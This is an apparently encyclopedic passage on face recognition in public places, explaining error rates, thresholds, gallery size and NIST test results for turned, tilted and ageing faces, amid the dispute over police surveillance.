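# Face recognition in public places: accuracy on turned, ageing and unaware faces, and the dispute over surveillance

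## How face search works and how its errors are counted

Face recognition software compares images of faces to determine whether they show the same person. Companies have sold it since the late 1990s. People use it to unlock phones and board aircraft. Police forces, shops and stadiums use it to look for particular people among everyone who passes a camera. Most of those passing have not asked for the comparison and may not know about it.

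Face recognition improved abruptly in the 2010s. NIST, the US measurement agency, has run public tests of the software since 2000, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports that error rates in 2018 were about a hundredth of those in 2010. NIST credits deep convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to tell faces apart by training on very large collections of photographs. Police and governments now want to use face recognition more widely in public spaces, while campaigners want them to limit it or stop. Much of the dispute is about error figures that sound alike but measure different things.

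### From photograph to score

The software first detects the faces in an image and aligns each one so that the eyes and other landmarks sit in standard positions. A neural network then converts each face into a list of numbers called a template or embedding. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. The software compares two faces by computing a similarity score from their templates, and it reports a match if the score reaches a set threshold. The face to be identified is called the probe, and the stored set of known faces is called the gallery.

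Templates are small, from under 100 bytes to about four kilobytes in NIST's 2019 tests, and every developer has its own format. A police force that changes its algorithm therefore has to compute new templates from the original photographs, according to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for forces in England and Wales. Old photographs remain useful because a search that failed with older software may succeed on the same images with newer software.

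Scores from different algorithms have no common unit. Patrick Grother (2026), the scientist who runs NIST's face tests, gives the results for two pictures of John Lennon about five years apart in his talk *Face Recognition*. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia scored the pair at 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored it at 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent gave the pair a score that 48% of pairs of different people would reach, which is not a match.

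A score can be interpreted only after someone has measured how often photos of two different people score that high with that version of the algorithm. Some British police systems use a threshold of 0.6, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. This does not mean the software is 60% sure of a match, because scores are not probabilities.

### A yes, an alert or a list

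Verification (1:1) checks whether two images show the same person, for example a photograph of a traveller and the one in their passport. Identification (1:N) searches for one face in a gallery of N people. A gallery of people whom an operator wants to find is called a watchlist. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, by Grother, Micheals and Phillips, showed that the watchlist search is the general case and that verification is a watchlist search with N = 1.

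An identification system can return its results as an alert or as a ranked list. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives a toy example in which a search finds eight similar faces, with scores of 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the operator sees only the first face, even though the second scored 2.998. With no threshold, the operator sees all eight and has to judge which of them, if any, is the right person.

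Police investigators have traditionally worked from the list of candidates, which always contains somebody, even when the person in the probe is not in the gallery. Every name is then wrong, and only the human reviewer can prevent a false lead. Reviewers also make mistakes, and a low score does little to help them rule someone out, because it can come from a different person or from a bad photograph of the right one.

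Some products fall in between. Grother describes a search like those offered by Clearview AI, a company that sells police access to a huge gallery of photographs from the web. The investigator starts with a threshold of 45 and gets nothing, then lowers it to 42 and gets two leads. Because the investigator can change the threshold during the search, an error rate measured at 45 doesn't apply to the results at 42.

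### Three modes of use

The Home Office, in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), distinguishes three ways in which British police use the technology.

Retrospective facial recognition compares a face in a previously recorded image with a gallery, normally of photographs taken when people were arrested. The image may come from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a video doorbell or social media. The system lists the most similar faces, a trained operator compares them with the image by eye, and an investigator reviews any match.

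Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist in real time. The software raises an alert when a face's similarity score passes the threshold, and an officer nearby decides whether to stop the person. The software can compare faces only inside what the College of Policing calls the zone of recognition, the space in front of the camera where faces are large and sharp enough. The zone is generally smaller than the camera's field of view, so a person can be plainly visible on the video and still not be compared. According to the Home Office, the system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who do not match, and police destroy the watchlist after each operation.

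In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs a person and uses a phone app to search a gallery on the spot. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* reports that officers typically use it when someone refuses to give a name or seems to have given a false one. Forces say it also helps identify people who are unconscious. Devon and Cornwall Police treat this as fundamentally different from live recognition, because an officer chooses to submit one particular face. The difference matters in practice because a live camera searches everyone who walks by, and nearly all of them aren't on any watchlist.

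### Posing, passing by and hiding

Accuracy also depends on what the person in the probe is doing. A cooperative subject poses for the camera. A non-cooperative subject does not, whether or not they know it is there, and an evading subject tries not to be recognised. Grother (2021), in *NIST Quality Evaluations*, arranged kinds of photograph on a scale of cooperation, with passport-style portraits and mugshots at the cooperative end, selfies and press photographs in the middle, and covert capture and public video at the other end.

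Most published figures come from tests of cooperative people. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) included people who never face the camera directly, but evasion was outside its scope. Its miss rates therefore apply to people such as a commuter looking at the pavement. They do not directly measure how well the software would recognise someone in a cap and mask who knows where the cameras are.

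### Why faces suit covert identification

Fingerprints and irises also identify people, but they are hard to collect unnoticed. In a 2026 talk, Grother compared them with faces for a related purpose, stealing a sample to impersonate someone. Stealing a fingerprint requires a mark left on a surface or a sharp photograph from close range. Reflections make an iris hard to photograph, and brown eyes need near-infrared light. An ordinary photograph taken in public is enough to capture a face.

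Hom and colleagues found that face recognition was possible at 300 metres, even through turbulent air, with a gallery of 48,000 and a threshold at which 1% of people not in the gallery triggered a match. Accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. They used long lenses and cooperative subjects, so the 300-metre result shows what is optically possible but can't be used to estimate how well a street camera would perform.

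A captured face is of little use without a named face to compare it with. Many named faces appear on social media, on company websites, and in pictures from conferences and weddings. Governments hold many more. POST counts over 16.5 million facial records in Britain's Police National Database, and images of over 45 million people in the passport database, which police have also searched.

A gallery entry does not need a name. NIST defines a gallery as templates plus whatever information accompanies the photographs, and one of its examples is an unknown person seen in London on 7 July 2005. A search against such an entry can establish that the same stranger was in two places, and a match with any named photograph can supply the name later.

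### Four error rates

A system can fail to recognise a person or mistake one person for another. Testers measure both errors separately for single comparisons and for searches, which gives four error rates.

| Rate | What testers run | What they count as an error |
|---|---|---|
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Comparisons between two images of one person | The score falls below the threshold |
| False match rate (FMR) | Comparisons between images of different people | The score reaches the threshold |
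| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | Searches for people who are in the gallery | The search fails to return the right person at or above the threshold |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Searches for people who are absent from the gallery | The search returns anyone at or above the threshold |

FNIR is also called the miss rate, and FPIR the false alarm rate. Each rate is a share of something different, as the middle column shows. FPIR is a share of searches for people who are not in the gallery, so it does not measure how often the system finds people who are.

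Raising the threshold means that fewer strangers match, so FMR and FPIR fall. But more genuine pairs score below it because of a shadow, a blur or ten more years of age, so FNMR and FNIR rise. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. An operator can choose the balance between the two kinds of error, but reducing one without increasing the other takes better software or better photographs.

NIST's 2019 report shows how steep the trade-off can be. The gallery held 26.1 million mugshots of 12 million people, and the algorithms date from 2018, so the absolute figures are out of date. With no threshold, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC failed to rank the right person first in 0.14% of searches. When NIST set the threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery returned anyone, the most accurate algorithm, another version from NEC, missed 7.9% of the people who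 were in it, so a vendor could truthfully have advertised either figure. All but two of the algorithms in that comparison missed more than 10%.

Grother told the trade magazine GCN (2018) that accuracy "cannot be stated as a single percentage". Accuracy figures are usable only if they include the rates of both false matches and missed matches, along with the gallery size, the threshold and the kind of photograph.

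### What a bigger gallery does

If a camera photographs someone who is not in the gallery, the software should report no match. To do that, it has to reject each of the N gallery faces.

A single comparison produces a false match with probability FMR, so it produces a correct rejection with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all N end in rejection is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. A false positive occurs in every other case:

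FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, this is very nearly N × FMR, so a gallery ten times as large produces about ten times as many false positives.

At an FMR of 1 in 100 million, the FPIR for a watchlist of 10,000 people is about 0.01%, or one false alarm in 10,000 searches. With the same algorithm, threshold and photographs, it is about 11% for a gallery of 12 million and would be about 36% for one of 45 million, the size of the British passport database.

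The effect makes verification figures a poor guide to searches. Apple gives a false match rate of about 1 in a million for Face ID, the system that unlocks its phones, which is strict for a phone with one owner. An algorithm running at the same rate against a watchlist of 10,000 would raise a false alarm for about one passer-by in 100. Against 12 million people, it would match almost everyone to at least one wrong person.

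An operator with a large gallery can offset the extra false alarms by raising the threshold, but the system then misses more people. FMR must fall to roughly 1 in 120 billion to bring FPIR back to 0.01% with 12 million people. NIST calculated from its 2018 mugshot tests that an FPIR of 1 in 400 already implied an FMR of about 1 in 10 billion. At higher thresholds, even the best algorithm's misses rose quickly.

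Without a threshold, the miss rate hardly depends on gallery size. In the same NIST tests, the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.26% of searches with a gallery of 640,000 people, and in 0.31% with a gallery of 12 million. Very large galleries are therefore practical for detectives with a list to review, but much harder to use for automatic alerts.

### Where the formula fails

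The formula assumes that every pair of strangers is equally likely to match and that the comparisons are independent, but neither assumption is exactly true.

Some pairs of people look much more alike than others. Identical twins often score above even strict thresholds, and FMR differs by sex, age and ancestry. NIST's June 2022 note *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* accounts for these demographic differences by replacing the single FMR with a separate rate for each pairing of groups, weighted by the number of people from each group in the gallery. Image quality also matters. Grother shows that very small faces, 32 by 24 pixels in his example, can produce high scores between different people, and that FMR rises as the head turns away from the camera.

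False matches of this kind tend to cluster in a few searches. One blurred probe may match dozens of gallery faces, but testers count that as a single false positive search, so the formula overstates FPIR for a given average FMR. Problems in the gallery's records can raise measured rates. If the same man is listed under two names, a search that correctly matches his face but returns the other name counts as an error.

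The software may also work differently from the model. NIST wrote in 2022 that most search algorithms carry out N separate comparisons, but a significant minority do not. Some developers adjust each score using the other scores from the same search, so whether two photographs match depends on who else is in the gallery. Others arrange the templates in a graph and follow links between similar faces instead of comparing the photograph with every entry. With some algorithms, FPIR stays roughly flat as the gallery grows, so the jump from 0.01% to 11% would not happen. A buyer can find out which kind a system is only by testing searches at realistic gallery sizes.

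A person who crosses a video camera's view appears in many frames, and the software may lose track of them and start again, running several searches on one face. Hom and colleagues count each person at most once, as a false positive if any of those searches produces a wrong match and as a miss only if all of them fail. Staying in view longer gives the system more chances to make both correct and false matches.

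The formula is still good enough to show when a claim needs explaining. The Home Office reports that, in National Physical Laboratory tests at the settings police use, the live system's chance of a false alert was at most 1 in 6,000 per person with a watchlist of 10,000 images. If the comparisons were independent, that would imply an FMR of about 1 in 60 million. Anyone proposing to run the same system with a watchlist of a million images would have to show either that the system does not follow the formula or that the threshold will be raised.

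### Fifty thousand passers-by

The mix of correct and false alerts depends on the system's error rates and, strongly, on how many of the people walking past are wanted. Suppose 50,000 people pass a live camera in a day, 10 of them are on the watchlist, and FNIR is 20%. The system finds 8 of the 10 and misses 2. The other 49,990 people should produce no alerts, but a small share of them will.

| FPIR | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
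|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | about 5 | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | about 50 | 86% |

In the second row the system treats 99.9% of the innocent passers-by correctly, and six out of seven alerts are still wrong. (FNIR stays at 20% in both rows to keep the comparison clean. In practice the looser threshold would also find slightly more of the wanted people.)

The general rule follows from the same count. If p is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, then

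share of alerts that are true = p(1 − FNIR) / [p(1 − FNIR) + (1 − p)FPIR]

The share of alerts that are false changes with p, even when the camera and threshold stay the same. At an FPIR of 1 in 10,000, only about 6% of alerts are false if the crowd contains 100 wanted people instead of 10, but about 86% are false if it contains just one. The same equipment could therefore look far more accurate outside a court on a day when many wanted people are due there than in a quiet shopping street.

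NIST observes that almost all watchlist searches are of people who are not on the list, and gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats. The casino uses a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in a million per comparison, so the chance that a search of the whole list produces a false alarm (the false positive identification rate, or FPIR) is 1 in 2,000. With 10,000 visitors a day, it can expect five false alarms daily, however few cheats turn up. Staff then have to check each one by looking more closely at the person's face, companions or car.

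"Accuracy" can thus refer to errors per face scanned or errors per alert. The College of Policing calculates its false alert rate per face scanned, dividing false alerts by the number of people who pass through the zone of recognition. Its example of one false alert per 1,000 people, or 0.1%, is the second row of the table. POST gives both kinds of figure for London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25, at a threshold of 0.6 and with watchlists compiled for each deployment. It reports a false positive rate of 0.0003% and says that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were true, which means about 0.5% of alerts were false. Both percentages count the same ten false alerts, but the second is about 1,600 times the first.

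False alerts can be counted per face scanned, which helps a passer-by judge the risk of a wrongful stop, or per alert, which helps an officer decide how far to trust one. The number of wanted people who walked past unnoticed can't be worked out from either rate or from ordinary deployment records, because nobody knows who was missed. To measure it, police put officers and staff on a special "Blue Watchlist", send them through the crowd, and count how many the system picks out.

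Accuracy figures for retrospective searches need even more careful interpretation, because these searches return a ranked list whether or not the person in the probe image is in the database. The Home Office states that the algorithm on the Police National Database, at the settings police use, found the correct match in 99% of searches when that person was in the database. This is a hit rate, 1 − FNIR. It does not measure how often reviewers choose a stranger from the list when the person is not in the database.

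## Tests with turned and tilted faces

People in public places rarely look straight at a camera. Testers describe head position with three angles: yaw (turning left or right), pitch (tilting up or down) and roll (leaning towards a shoulder). Software can correct roll by rotating the picture, but yaw and pitch change which parts of the face are visible, and rotation can't restore the hidden parts.

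In his June 2026 talk, subtitled "A solved problem?", Grother used the term "capture envelope" for the range of conditions in which face recognition is expected to work. The envelope covers pose, lighting, expression, resolution, blur, covered faces, closed eyes, and compression or distortion of the image. For pose, he gave limits of 5 degrees of yaw, 5 degrees of pitch and 8 degrees of roll in either direction. Someone sitting for a passport photograph can stay inside those limits, but a pedestrian usually won't. The best software now works well outside them, though with more errors, and the size of the increase depends heavily on the developer.

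### What a turned head hides

A photograph taken at a yaw of 90 degrees shows one eye, one cheek and the outline of the nose. The gallery photograph normally shows the face from the front, so the two pictures have only part of the face in common, and they show that part from different angles. A frontal photograph shows the width of the nose and the spacing of the eyes but very little of how far the nose projects, and a profile shows the reverse.

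Turning the head also disrupts alignment, which typically relies on the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The apparent distance between the eyes shrinks roughly with the cosine of the yaw, to about 71% of its frontal width at 45 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees. Enlarging the picture to restore the standard spacing makes the rest of the face too big for the frame. Close to 90 degrees, the far eye and the far corner of the mouth disappear, and the software has to estimate their positions.

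The third difficulty is that developers collect most of their training photographs from the web, where people tend to face the camera. If a training set has many frontal photographs of a person but no profiles, the network is not trained to give the two views similar templates. Academic test sets have had the same bias. *Test-Time Augmentation for Pose-invariant Face Recognition* (2025) describes most images in Labeled Faces in the Wild, for years the standard benchmark, as frontal or nearly frontal.

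### Generating the missing view

The oldest remedy is to redraw the face from the front before comparing it. DeepFace, a system that Facebook researchers published in 2014, fitted a three-dimensional model to each face to turn it forwards. Later researchers trained generative networks to fill in the missing half. Both methods infer the hidden side, usually from symmetry or from what other faces look like. A scar on the hidden cheek is therefore lost, and an invented feature may resemble somebody else's.

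Stanishev, Lu and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Pose-invariant face recognition via feature-space pose frontalization*, convert the features of a profile photograph into those that a frontal photograph of the same person would have produced, without generating a frontal image. The network computes features from the profile, and an added module converts them. They train it in two stages, a general one and a fine-tuning stage that directs the network's attention to particular features. On five benchmarks, the method beat earlier techniques for turned faces and kept its accuracy on ordinary photographs, which matters because a system in use has to handle both.

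Generated images can also go into the training set. *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization* (2025) describes a model that turns frontal faces sideways, trained on paired frontal and profile photographs of about 50,000 people. A developer can use such a model to add side views to a training set that has few. An error in one generated training picture does less harm than an error in the probe, because the network learns from millions of pictures and no match depends on a single one. Developers do this extra work before the system is installed, so it doesn't slow searches.

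*Test-Time Augmentation* adds generated poses during comparison, so an operator can keep an existing network. The experiments covered networks of several designs and sizes, trained on 0.49 million to 12 million images. Each comparison requires extra computation, which is tolerable for a detective with one photograph but less so for a camera facing a crowd.

Developers can also collect more real photographs. According to NIST, early deep networks were trained on many pictures of each of about 10,000 people, and later ones on pictures of around 10 million people. NIST credits this kind of training for a tolerance of varied poses, lighting and expressions that older software lacked.

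### Changing what the network learns

A larger training set helps only if training makes the network produce similar outputs for different views of the same person. Developers do this through the loss, a measure of the error in the network's output, which training gradually reduces. ArcFace, which Jiankang Deng and colleagues introduced in 2018, became one of the standard losses for face recognition.

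Imagine each template as an arrow. During training, every person in the training set also has a reference arrow, which the network adjusts as it learns. For a photograph of person y, let θ_y be the angle between the photograph's arrow and that person's reference arrow, and let θ_j be the angle to the reference arrow of some other person j. The ArcFace loss is

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_(j≠y) e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

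The sum runs over everyone else in the training set. The constant s controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in angle, and m is the margin, a penalty added only to the angle for the correct person. Deng and colleagues used a margin of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), so a photograph whose arrow lies 40 degrees from the correct person's reference arrow is scored as if it lay 69 degrees away. The network can reduce the loss only by placing each person's photographs much closer together than it needs to tell the training faces apart, and this leaves room between people it has never seen.

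The formula has no term for pose. The margin pulls profiles of person y towards the same arrow as that person's frontal photographs only if the training set includes those profiles.

The margin can make a network learn from noise when training pictures are so blurred or small that nobody could tell who they show. AdaFace, by Minchul Kim, Anil Jain and Xiaoming Liu (2022), uses the length of the arrow as a rough sign of image quality, since poor pictures tend to produce short arrows. It then adjusts the margin for each picture so that difficult examples, such as turned heads, count for more when the picture is good and for less when it is bad. AdaFace mainly addresses low image quality, and any benefit for pose is indirect.

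Other methods give the network the positions of facial keypoints, such as the eyes and mouth corners. The network can then identify a patch of the image as "just below the left eye" even when poor alignment has put it in the wrong place. These methods work only as well as the keypoint detector, which has fewer visible features to use when the head is turned.

### More than one photograph per person

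An operator who can't change the software can still add photographs to the gallery. In 2019 NIST reported that storing several images of each person cut misses by as much as half, but its detailed figures are less encouraging. With one recent mugshot for each of 12 million people, an NEC algorithm failed to put the right person among its top 50 candidates in 0.25% of searches. With each person's full history of mugshots, it failed in 0.09%. NIST then removed unsuitable test images, including profile views, pictures of objects and mislabelled records, and the rates became 0.08% with one mugshot and 0.09% with the full history. For this algorithm, the extra photographs had mostly helped when one was unusable. After the same correction, a Microsoft algorithm still did slightly better with the full history, missing 0.06% against 0.09% with one mugshot.

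These extra photographs were nearly all frontal, so the results don't measure what police would gain by enrolling left and right profiles. Police have photographed suspects from the side for more than a century, and NIST recommends collecting these views for human reviewers, who can use details such as the shape of the ear. A gallery with side views would also let the software compare a turned probe with a photograph taken from a similar angle, which would remove much of the difficulty.

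### What the academic benchmarks can measure

Researchers usually test these remedies on CFP-FP, a set of photographs of 500 people, with 10 frontal and 4 profile images of each. For each of 7,000 frontal-profile pairs, the software has to decide whether both images show the same person. The profiles are described as 90-degree views, but *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization* measured the pairs and found an average yaw difference of about 69 degrees.

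*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) lists a network called CQA-Face that decides 98.49% of the pairs correctly, which leaves about 106 wrong answers. Improving the score by a tenth of a percentage point means getting only seven more pairs right. The set is also far too small to measure the false match rates that matter to police. Even if all 7,000 pairs showed different people, nobody could use them to measure a rate of one in a million, let alone the much lower rates that a search of a large gallery needs. NIST likewise called Labeled Faces in the Wild an easy task because the usual measure tolerates very high false match rates.

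NIST's own tests are large, and they show that algorithms have become better at recognising turned faces. But companies submit finished software and don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much each remedy contributed.

### Profiles searched against 1.6 million mugshots

NIST set aside 200,000 side-view photographs for its hardest pose test. Police took each one in the same session as a frontal mugshot, with the same standardised equipment. The lighting is even and the pictures are sharp, so the test comes close to isolating the effect of a 90-degree turn from other causes of error.

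In 2018 a few algorithms could match a side view of a face to a frontal photograph, an ability NIST called a "long-sought milestone". Their accuracy approached that of the best algorithms of about 2010 when comparing frontal photographs with each other.

Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* (2023) reports the results NIST published in March 2023 for galleries of 1.6 million. Neurotechnology sells face recognition and had an algorithm in the test, which it says ranked in the top 4% of 341 submissions for mugshots and profiles. The table shows the lowest miss rate of any algorithm, then Neurotechnology's. Under "No threshold", a miss means that the right person was not ranked first. Under "Strict threshold", only 0.3% of searches for people absent from the gallery returned anyone.

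| Probe | Best, no threshold | Best, strict threshold | Neurotechnology, no threshold | Neurotechnology, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal mugshot | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| Border-crossing photo | 0.09% | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.72% |
| Kiosk photo, head mostly tilted down | 3.87% | 4.77% | 5.10% | 24.12% |
| Profile mugshot | 5.17% | 5.89% | 5.81% | 16.00% |

Turning the head to the side multiplied the best miss rate by about 60. The best algorithm could still identify nearly 19 out of 20 people, from among 1.6 million candidates, using a view that showed half of their face. Neurotechnology's algorithm was almost as accurate for an investigator reading a ranked list, with a miss rate of 5.81% against 5.17% for the best. In a system that raises automatic alerts, however, it would have missed almost three times as many people as the best algorithm, because its score for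 the right person was often the highest in the gallery but still too low to pass the threshold.

The best figures in 2025 were about the same as in March 2023. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk at a NIST conference, Klare (2025) reported that several algorithms ranked the right person first among 1.6 million for about 95% of profile photographs. Klare, who works for ROC, a company that sells the technology, presented this as a sign of great progress, which it is compared with 2018. No software may be able to fix some of the remaining 5% of errors. Klare asked whether the errors that remain in NIST's frontal mugshot test come from the algorithms or from faults in the photographs and labels, and the question applies at least as well to profiles.

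### Heads tilted down

The kiosk row in the table concerns pitch. The photographs come from immigration kiosks with a camera fixed above a touchscreen. Travellers look down at the screen, sometimes by more than 45 degrees, while the camera takes the picture, and nothing checks the pose. The frame may cut off the top of a tall person's head, occasionally down to the nose or mouth. A short person's picture may contain only the upper part of the face.

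When NIST introduced these images, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that error rates were often above 20%, even for the more accurate algorithms. They attributed the errors to both the cropping and the tilt, but the published rates don't separate the two. The best algorithms have since improved greatly, but the rest have not caught up. In a related verification test, which compares kiosk pictures with border-crossing photographs at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the lowest miss rate in October 2026 was 3.34% and the median developer's was 13.17%. These errors occurred with cooperative people standing within arm's reach of the camera. A camera mounted above a pavement also captures faces from above, but from much further away.

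### Turns of 45 degrees or more at the border

NIST also has a verification category for large turns. It compares frontal visa portraits with webcam pictures that border staff take of travellers, using only pairs in which the yaw differs by at least 45 degrees. The webcam pictures vary in quality because staff take them in a hurry and strong light from behind can leave the face dark. The eyes are on average only 38 pixels apart.

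Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) summarises NIST's table as it stood on 19 October 2026, with one algorithm for each of 451 developers. At a false match rate of one in a million:

| Visa portrait against border photograph | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Yaw differs by 45 degrees or more | 0.24% | 3.85% |

A large turn nearly doubled the lowest error rate and multiplied the median by five. The median developer's error rate is about 6 times the lowest on all pairs and 16 times the lowest on turned ones, so the choice of supplier matters more for turned faces than for frontal ones. A good result on mugshots is an imperfect guide to accuracy on turned faces. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade press report from early 2026, puts a new ROC algorithm fourth for mugshots and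 14th for turned faces.

These rates look much better than those for profiles, mainly because the task is easier. Both eyes are usually still visible at 45 degrees, and the threshold is looser than in the profile searches. In those searches, an FPIR of 0.3% with 1.6 million people implies a false match rate of roughly 1 in 500 million per comparison, if the comparisons are independent. Klare wants NIST to report verification errors at false match rates of one in 10 million and one in 100 million, because the leading algorithms are hard to tell apart at the present settings.

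Accuracy has improved fastest on turned faces. Klare compared the ten best algorithms less than three years old with the ten best older ones, as of April 2025. Errors had hardly changed on frontal mugshots, but they had fallen by a factor of about 1.3 on kiosk pictures, about 1.5 on ordinary border photographs and more than 3 on faces turned more than 45 degrees to the side. The lowest error rate of any single algorithm fell much less, from 0.31% in March 2023 to 0.24% in October 2026, so much of the recent gain probably came from other companies catching up with the leader. In March 2025 sixth-placed Facephi had an error rate of 0.43%, according to Biometric Update's *Japan's tech giants, Facephi, Innovatrics climb NIST face biometrics ranks*.

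### One portrait among 12 million

Grother has used his own face to show an audience what these figures mean. He put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with other photographs of himself. In an earlier version of the demonstration, with 15 algorithms from about 2023, the photographs that brought up the 2004 portrait in first place with a high score included one with sunglasses, one in shadow, and ones with his face turned 50 and 60 degrees.

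For the June 2026 talk he repeated the exercise with 10 algorithms. A search with a 2014 photograph at 90 degrees of yaw now found the portrait, although the two pictures were taken ten years apart. Searches with pictures at 40 and 55 degrees of pitch, and with a driving licence photograph from 2021, also found it.

Some photographs still failed, including one that didn't bring up the portrait in the top 50 candidates. Another worked with only one algorithm, from a Chinese developer, which ranked the portrait fifteenth. A third photograph brought the portrait up first, but with a weak score. That result would help a detective going through a list but would not trigger an automatic alert.

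This demonstration used only one person, so it can't give an error rate. Grother was already an adult in 2004, so his face had finished growing. He may be unusually easy or unusually hard to recognise, and he chose the photographs. All the searches were for someone in the gallery, so they can't show how often a profile of someone outside it would produce an equally confident match with the wrong person. The exercise does show that a full profile and a ten-year-old portrait can be enough to pick one person out of 12 million. In the larger profile test, the miss rate was about 5% when no years had passed between the photographs.

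In answer to the question in his subtitle, Grother said a search will succeed every time if it uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image's quality stays within the capture envelope. He gave the photograph's maximum age only as "X years". *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation*, Liguori's (2026) summary of the talk for the same meeting, lists bad angles among the cases where the technology still fails, along with twins, lookalikes and poor image quality.

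### False matches rise with yaw too

Grother's results show that, at a given threshold, greater yaw makes a face more likely both to be missed and to match a stranger. If turned faces simply scored lower against everybody, the system would miss more people but raise fewer false alarms. False matches probably increase because the template of a turned face contains less about the person and more about the pose, so the templates of two strangers can be more similar when they are seen from the side than from the front.

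This is a problem for any system with one fixed threshold. For example, a camera might scan 50,000 people a day against a watchlist of 10,000, with a threshold that gives a false match rate of 1 in 100 million for frontal faces. If everyone faced the camera, it would produce about five false alerts a day. But suppose a fifth of the people had their heads turned, and their false match rate was ten times as high (a factor invented for this example). The 40,000 frontal faces would produce about four false alerts and the 10,000 turned ones about ten, nearly tripling the total.

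Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this problem, because a setting strict enough to protect strangers with turned faces from false matches misses more wanted people at every angle. A better design would estimate the yaw of each face and apply a stricter threshold to larger turns, or refuse to compare faces beyond some angle. Klare thinks flagging and rejecting bad images is often the best an operator can hope for. But a refusal is also a miss if the person was on the watchlist, and anyone reporting accuracy should count it as one.

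The published error rates for turned faces may hide part of this problem. According to Neurotechnology's description of the 45-degree category, NIST also restricts the pairs of different people to large turns, then reports misses at a false match rate of one in a million among those pairs. This in effect gives turned faces their own threshold, which is a fair way to compare algorithms. An operator who sets a single threshold on frontal portraits should expect a false match rate above one in a million among turned faces, and somewhat fewer misses than NIST reports.

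### From still photographs to streets

NIST's pose tests vary the angle of the head and hold most other conditions steady. This helps isolate the effect of pose, but it means the results cannot be used as error rates for the street. The person in a profile mugshot is standing still in good light, and the traveller at the border is a metre or so from a webcam and wants to get through. On a street, the turned head may also be small, moving, badly lit and half hidden by a hood or another pedestrian. These problems tend to make each other worse. For example, only half of a face is visible in profile, so a scarf leaves little to match.

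A NIST test with press-style photographs gives some idea of the effect of several problems at once. Press photographers use good cameras and pick their best shots, but the people in these pictures had not posed, their heads pointed in all directions, and hair or hands covered some faces. In March 2023 the lowest miss rate for such pictures was 2.93%, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. For border photographs turned by 45 degrees or more, it was 0.31%, even at a threshold ten times as strict.

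Tests on single photographs can also understate how well the technology would work on a street, because on video a single glance towards the lens may give the software a nearly frontal face. How often that happens depends on where the camera is and what people are looking at, and a collection of stills doesn't record either. Klare was enthusiastic about the profile results but called them a test under constrained conditions, and he asked NIST to add the images from its video evaluation to its regular tests.

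## Tests with photographs taken years apart

Faces change with age, so a gallery photograph is usable only for a limited time. Grother gave that limit as "X years", without specifying a number. It may be a matter of months for a toddler, but it is well over a decade for a middle-aged adult when a leading algorithm is used.

### How ageing lowers the score

An adult's skull has stopped growing, so the spacing of the eyes and the shape of the brow change very little. But the skin creases and sags, fat moves down the face, and hair thins or turns grey. Each of these changes makes a new template slightly less like the old one and lowers the similarity score. The system still matches the two photographs until the score falls below the threshold. A pair of sharp frontal portraits can lose a lot of similarity before that happens, but a pair that started just above the threshold, perhaps because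 of a bad angle, fails early.

Children's faces change shape quickly. The jaw lengthens, the bridge of the nose rises, and the face grows much more than the eyes do. When software scales two pictures of the same child to the same distance between the eyes, the mouth and chin are lower in the later one.

### Following the same people

One way to measure the effect of ageing is to track each person's scores across many photographs taken over several years. Best-Rowden and Jain (2015), of Michigan State University, used police files containing 147,784 mugshots of 18,007 repeat offenders. Each person had at least five photographs, spread over 5 to 16 years, with an average of eight photographs over 8.5 years.

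Best-Rowden and Jain wanted to know how much people differ, since some faces "age well" and others change drastically. Studies of this kind use a multilevel (or mixed-effects) model, which gives each person a separate trend line:

score = (a + aᵢ) + (b + bᵢ) × t + e

Here t is the number of years since the first photograph, a is the average starting score, and b is the average change per year, which is negative if scores decline. The terms aᵢ and bᵢ are person i's departures from those averages, and e is the effect of that day's light, expression and camera. Grother, who illustrates the model with iris scans, warns against fitting one regression line to everybody's scores. If the people with the longest gaps happened to be those whose photographs always score poorly, that line would slope downwards even if no face had changed.

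Researchers can use the model to estimate how many years a stored photograph remains usable. If scores are normally distributed, 99% of them lie above a point 2.33 standard deviations below the average. The photograph remains usable until that point falls to the threshold. The spread of scores widens with time because people age at different rates, so the estimate depends heavily on the people whose faces change fastest. MSUToday (2017), the university's news service, reported Best-Rowden and Jain's finding that 99% of face images could still be recognised up to six years later.

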